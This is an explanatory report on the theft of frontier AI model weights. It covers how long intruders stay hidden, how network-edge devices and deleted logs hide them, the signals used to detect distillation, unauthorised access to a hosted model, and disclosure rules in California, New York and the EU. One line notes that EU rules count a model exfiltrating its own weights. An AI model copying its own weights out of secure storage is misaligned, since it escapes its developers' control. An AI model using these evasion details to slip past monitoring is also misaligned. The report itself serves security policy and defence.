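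An intelligence service might learn of a theft from the thief's side, through intercepted messages, an agent or a defector. People outside these services don't know how often this happens. Even when it does, a public warning might expose the source, so the service might tell the developer and ask it to keep quiet, or tell nobody.

Ordinary victims of hacking often learn of it from someone else. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), an annual study by Google's incident-response firm, covers the attacks the firm investigated in 2025. Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases, an outside party told them in 34%, and the attackers announced themselves in the remaining 14%. Outside parties can often see an attack because it touches their own systems or customers, but few could see a stolen copy of a model running on a foreign agency's machines.

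Attacks might expose a thief if they look too capable. If a group that had always relied on old flaws suddenly used several new browser exploits in a month, investigators would ask where it got them. This clue lost most of its value once anyone could download GLM-5.3, and even before then it would have been ambiguous. The group might have hired better people, bought the exploits, or used a strong model that its government had trained in secret. After the Taiwan intrusion, investigators had the attackers' files and still could not identify the model.

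### How long intruders stay hidden

Security companies measure dwell time, which is how long an intruder is in a network before being discovered. The median in Mandiant's 2025 investigations was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. If a theft of weights were discovered that quickly, the delay would use up only a small part of a six-month window.

The figure is a poor guide to weight theft because it combines very different kinds of intruders. Ransomware criminals, who lock a company's files and demand money, have to announce themselves, and in 44% of ransomware cases they were the ones who told the victim. Intruders who want to stay hidden go undetected much longer. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers, who take jobs at foreign companies under false identities. Intrusions that used BRICKSTORM, a stealthy backdoor, lasted an average of 393 days.

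Suppose a state's hackers had broken into Anthropic on 7 April 2026, the day it announced Mythos Preview. If detection took the typical 122 days, Anthropic would have found them on 7 August, a week before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. If it took 393 days, Anthropic would find them in May 2027.

Even these figures are too low, because they come only from intrusions that somebody discovered and Mandiant investigated. An undiscovered intruder has no dwell time to report. Nobody knows what share of espionage intrusions investigators discover, but if it is less than half, the true median is longer than any number they could publish.

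*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) explains that some intruders are hard to find because they hide in equipment at the edge of a network, such as routers and the devices that handle staff connections from home. These devices can't run the usual security software and have little storage, so an investigator who examines one later may find almost nothing. Many companies also delete their logs after 90 days, long before they discover an intruder of this kind.

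If logs are missing, a developer might discover that someone had been in its network for a year but be unable to tell whether they had reached the weights. Mandiant warns that a company in this position may have to assume the worst and announce it.

Leading AI developers presumably monitor their networks more closely than the average Mandiant client does, and the servers that hold their weights most closely. But they also attract more skilled intruders. Security reviews reportedly placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below RAND's level 3, which makes it hard to assume that closer monitoring outweighs the intruders' greater skill.

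### Two cases that came to light

The best-known breach of the limits on Mythos Preview was unauthorised use of a hosted model. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* summarises Bloomberg's account, in which members of a group on the chat service Discord said they had reached the model on 7 April, the day it was announced, and used it to build simple websites. They had reportedly guessed its web address. Anthropic was investigating a possible route through an outside vendor's systems and had no evidence that its own systems were affected.

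Bloomberg published the story two weeks later. Anthropic had said it was investigating the report, which leaves open whether it had already noticed the group. The public found out because the users talked to a journalist, which government hackers would be unlikely to do. This was an easy case because the model was running on servers whose operators could check the logs and shut the group out.

Distillation also leaves traces with the developer. The NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accuses six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, of taking billions of tokens from American models through millions of requests. The agencies list the models DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 and the skills it sought, and report that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 on a significant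 amount of data from Claude Fable 5.

Distillers have to send a huge number of requests, and the pattern looks odd. The agencies tell developers to look for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, subscriptions with far more use than one person could account for, and volumes typical of a large company. They also suggest comparing records between companies, because distillers spread their requests around. A developer that suspects distillation can also change its answers slightly to make them less useful as training material. None of these measures work against a thief who has the weights, because the thief never needs to send the developer another request.

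Even with these traces, the advisory came almost two years after the earliest campaigns it describes. The delay shows how long official public warnings can take, but it is weak evidence of how quickly a developer can notice a campaign, since developers may have noticed and blocked many of the accounts long before the advisory.

### What to infer from silence

No confirmed theft of a leading model's weights has become public. This is less reassuring if the public would have been unlikely to hear of one.

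Suppose thieves have stolen the model weights of 20 out of 100 developers in the same position. If the public hears about half of the thefts, 10 remain secret, so 10 of the 90 developers with no publicly known theft, or 11%, have had their weights stolen. If the public hears about only a tenth of the thefts, 18 remain secret, and the share rises to 18 of 98, or 18%.

In general, if q is the chance of a theft before anyone considers the silence and d is the chance that a theft would have become known, the chance of a theft given silence is

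q(1 − d) / [q(1 − d) + (1 − q)]

The value of q matters as much as d, and nobody can measure it:

| Chance that a theft would be known | If the starting chance is 5% | If it is 20% | If it is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| 10% | 4.5% | 18% | 47% |
| 50% | 2.6% | 11% | 33% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 2.4% | 9% |

Silence is strong evidence against a theft only in the bottom row. In the second row it barely changes the probability of one, so someone who thought a theft fairly likely in April should still have thought so in May.

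The chance of hearing about a theft grows with time. If a developer has the same chance of finding an intruder every day, and the median time to detection is 122 days, it has about a 10% chance of finding one within 18 days. A starting estimate of 20% that the weights were stolen on the day Mythos Preview launched would have fallen to 18% if no theft had been announced by 25 April, and to 11% if none had been announced by 7 August. This assumes that developers eventually find every intruder and announce it at once. Both assumptions are optimistic.

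The second assumption, that the developer would announce a theft, is the weaker one. If a developer has a 50% chance of noticing a theft, and a 40% chance of announcing it while the window is open if it does notice, the public has a 20% chance of hearing about it. If the developer says nothing, there is still a 17% chance that a theft took place. A statement that it has found no sign of theft is better evidence than silence, because it removes the doubt about whether the developer would speak, but it can't make up for weak detection.

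### Who has to be told

Laws passed in California and New York, and the European Union's code of practice, include rules on AI incidents that mention the theft of weights.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text, lists four kinds of incident, including unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their removal, "that results in death or bodily injury". If nobody is hurt, the developer doesn't have to report a theft of weights under this part of the definition.

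Another kind of incident is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means that a single event kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The event could be a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. A state that uses a stolen model to read another government's email would fall far below this threshold. If the thief did cause a disaster, the developer would still have to connect it to the stolen copy without being able to see the requests sent to that copy.

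If a critical safety incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. A theft counts as a critical safety incident only after somebody has been hurt. On a plain reading, the rule therefore applies when a stolen model has injured people and may injure more, but not in the weeks before, when a warning could prevent the first injury.

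New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and copies California's definition nearly word for word (New York State Senate, 2026). Its deadline is shorter, at 72 hours, and runs from when the developer has good reason to believe that an incident has occurred, so a developer can't put off reporting until its investigation is complete. Reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the department has been a leading cybersecurity regulator for almost a decade, so it might understand what a theft of weights meant.

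An earlier version of the New York law defined safety incidents more broadly. According to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*, the definition covered events that demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm, and it listed the "compromise or release of model weights" as a possible cause. Under that definition, a theft of Mythos Preview's weights could well have counted even before anyone used them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments adopting California's wording on 27 March 2026, eleven days before Anthropic announced the model.

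Only the European rules cover the theft itself. Developers who sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI promise to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the exfiltration of model weights, within five days of learning of it or reasonably suspecting it. *AI Act Documents* defines exfiltration as access to the weights, or their transfer out of secure storage, by the model itself or an unauthorised person. The report goes to the European Commission's AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities, and must include what the developer has done and what it recommends that the authorities do. The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has dealt with the incident.

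The code is voluntary. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, but Meta refused to sign. The European Commission has been able to enforce the underlying law, the AI Act, on developers of the most advanced models since 2 August 2026. The Act also requires reports of serious incidents. But the European Commission's *Recital 115*, an explanatory passage of the Act, refers to incidents caused by the development or use of a model, and a theft with no known consequences fits that wording less clearly than it fits the code.

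| Rule | Is theft alone enough? | Who receives the report | Deadline | Must anyone warn defenders? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | No, someone must be killed or injured | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | No |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | No, same condition | Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | No |
| EU code of practice | Yes, for companies that signed | AI Office, and national authorities where applicable | 5 days | No |

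The last column is the same in every row. Officials in both states may pass a report to other parts of government. California's officials must consider trade secrets and security when they do, and New York's may consider them. Both states exempt the reports from public-records laws. They will publish yearly summaries with the names removed, California from 2027 and New York from 2028, which is too late for someone planning repairs around a six-month window. A European official who received a report could alert national cybersecurity agencies, but the code's section on incidents doesn't require it.

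Both American laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it. A developer that knew of a theft and publicly described its weights as safe might break this rule, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Staying silent about the theft would not break it. Listed companies may also have to notify their investors, as F5 did.

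### Reasons to delay a warning

A developer that has just discovered a theft has some good reasons to delay announcing it. The intruder may still be inside its systems, and an early announcement would give them time to destroy evidence or copy a newer model before the company shuts them out. Investigators need a few days, perhaps a few weeks, to find every way the intruder can get in.

The usual reason for keeping quiet about a software flaw doesn't apply to stolen weights, however. F5 waited partly because its patches were not ready, and details of the flaws would have helped other attackers. With stolen weights there is no patch to wait for, and once the developer has closed the way in, news of the theft gives other attackers nothing they can use.

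The toy model of repairs can put rough numbers on a delay. Suppose a thief copies the model two months into a six-month window, the developer notices at once, and defenders triple their pace as soon as they hear. The table shows how much exposure each delay adds, compared with an immediate warning:

| Defenders hear after | Comparable delay | Added exposure, in backlog-months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | New York's deadline | 0.04 |
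| 5 days | The EU code's deadline | 0.07 |
| 15 days | California's deadline | 0.21 |
| 67 days | F5's wait before its announcement | 0.72 |
| 122 days | Median time to discover a spy | 0.89 |

The last figure equals the loss if no one is ever told, because the six months are over by then. Delaying a warning by a few days for an investigation sacrifices little, but delaying it by two months sacrifices most of what it could have saved. The deadlines in the table apply to reports to officials, so defenders would be told later than that, or never.

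The thief's reaction to an announcement is a more serious worry. A state that has held back to protect its secret no longer has that reason to hold back once the secret is out. It might use all its exploits in the week of the announcement, or publish the weights to hide its own attacks among everyone else's. A ministry that had never been a target might become one. But the thief would have the same incentive once an equally capable open-weight model was released, and without a warning the ministry would have fixed fewer vulnerabilities by then.

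The developer may also be unsure whether the weights were stolen, knowing only that someone was in the network. A false alarm wastes money, causes outages through hurried patches, and makes people less willing to believe the next warning. But a warning can be justified without certainty. If a false alarm does a quarter as much harm as failing to warn about a real theft, warning people does more good than harm on average once the chance of theft passes 20%. If the two harms are equal, the threshold is 50%.

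A developer also has selfish reasons to stay silent. Anthropic and OpenAI sell closed models partly on the promise that they can control them, and admitting a theft would badly damage that promise. New York's fines start at $1 million and rise to $3 million for repeat violations, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, which is small for companies of this size. A developer would have no duty to report a theft that has hurt nobody, so it would not be fined for staying silent.

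The developer could instead warn a limited group first. When Anthropic uncovered the espionage campaign of 2025, it could tell the targets privately because its logs showed who they were. After a theft, it would have no logs identifying the targets, but it could start with the members of its limited-access programme, who maintain much of the world's important software and already have lists of flaws to repair. The message could be short, because defenders can change their repair schedule once they know that an attacker has a Mythos-class model, even if they don't know how the attacker got it.

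Private warnings leak, as the PHP maintainers found in October, and the more organisations are warned, the sooner the thief finds out. Such warnings also miss the hospitals, small companies and volunteer maintainers who are not on any notification list. A government could urge everyone to patch faster without saying why, but too few Windows users installed the unexplained patch released before WannaCry.
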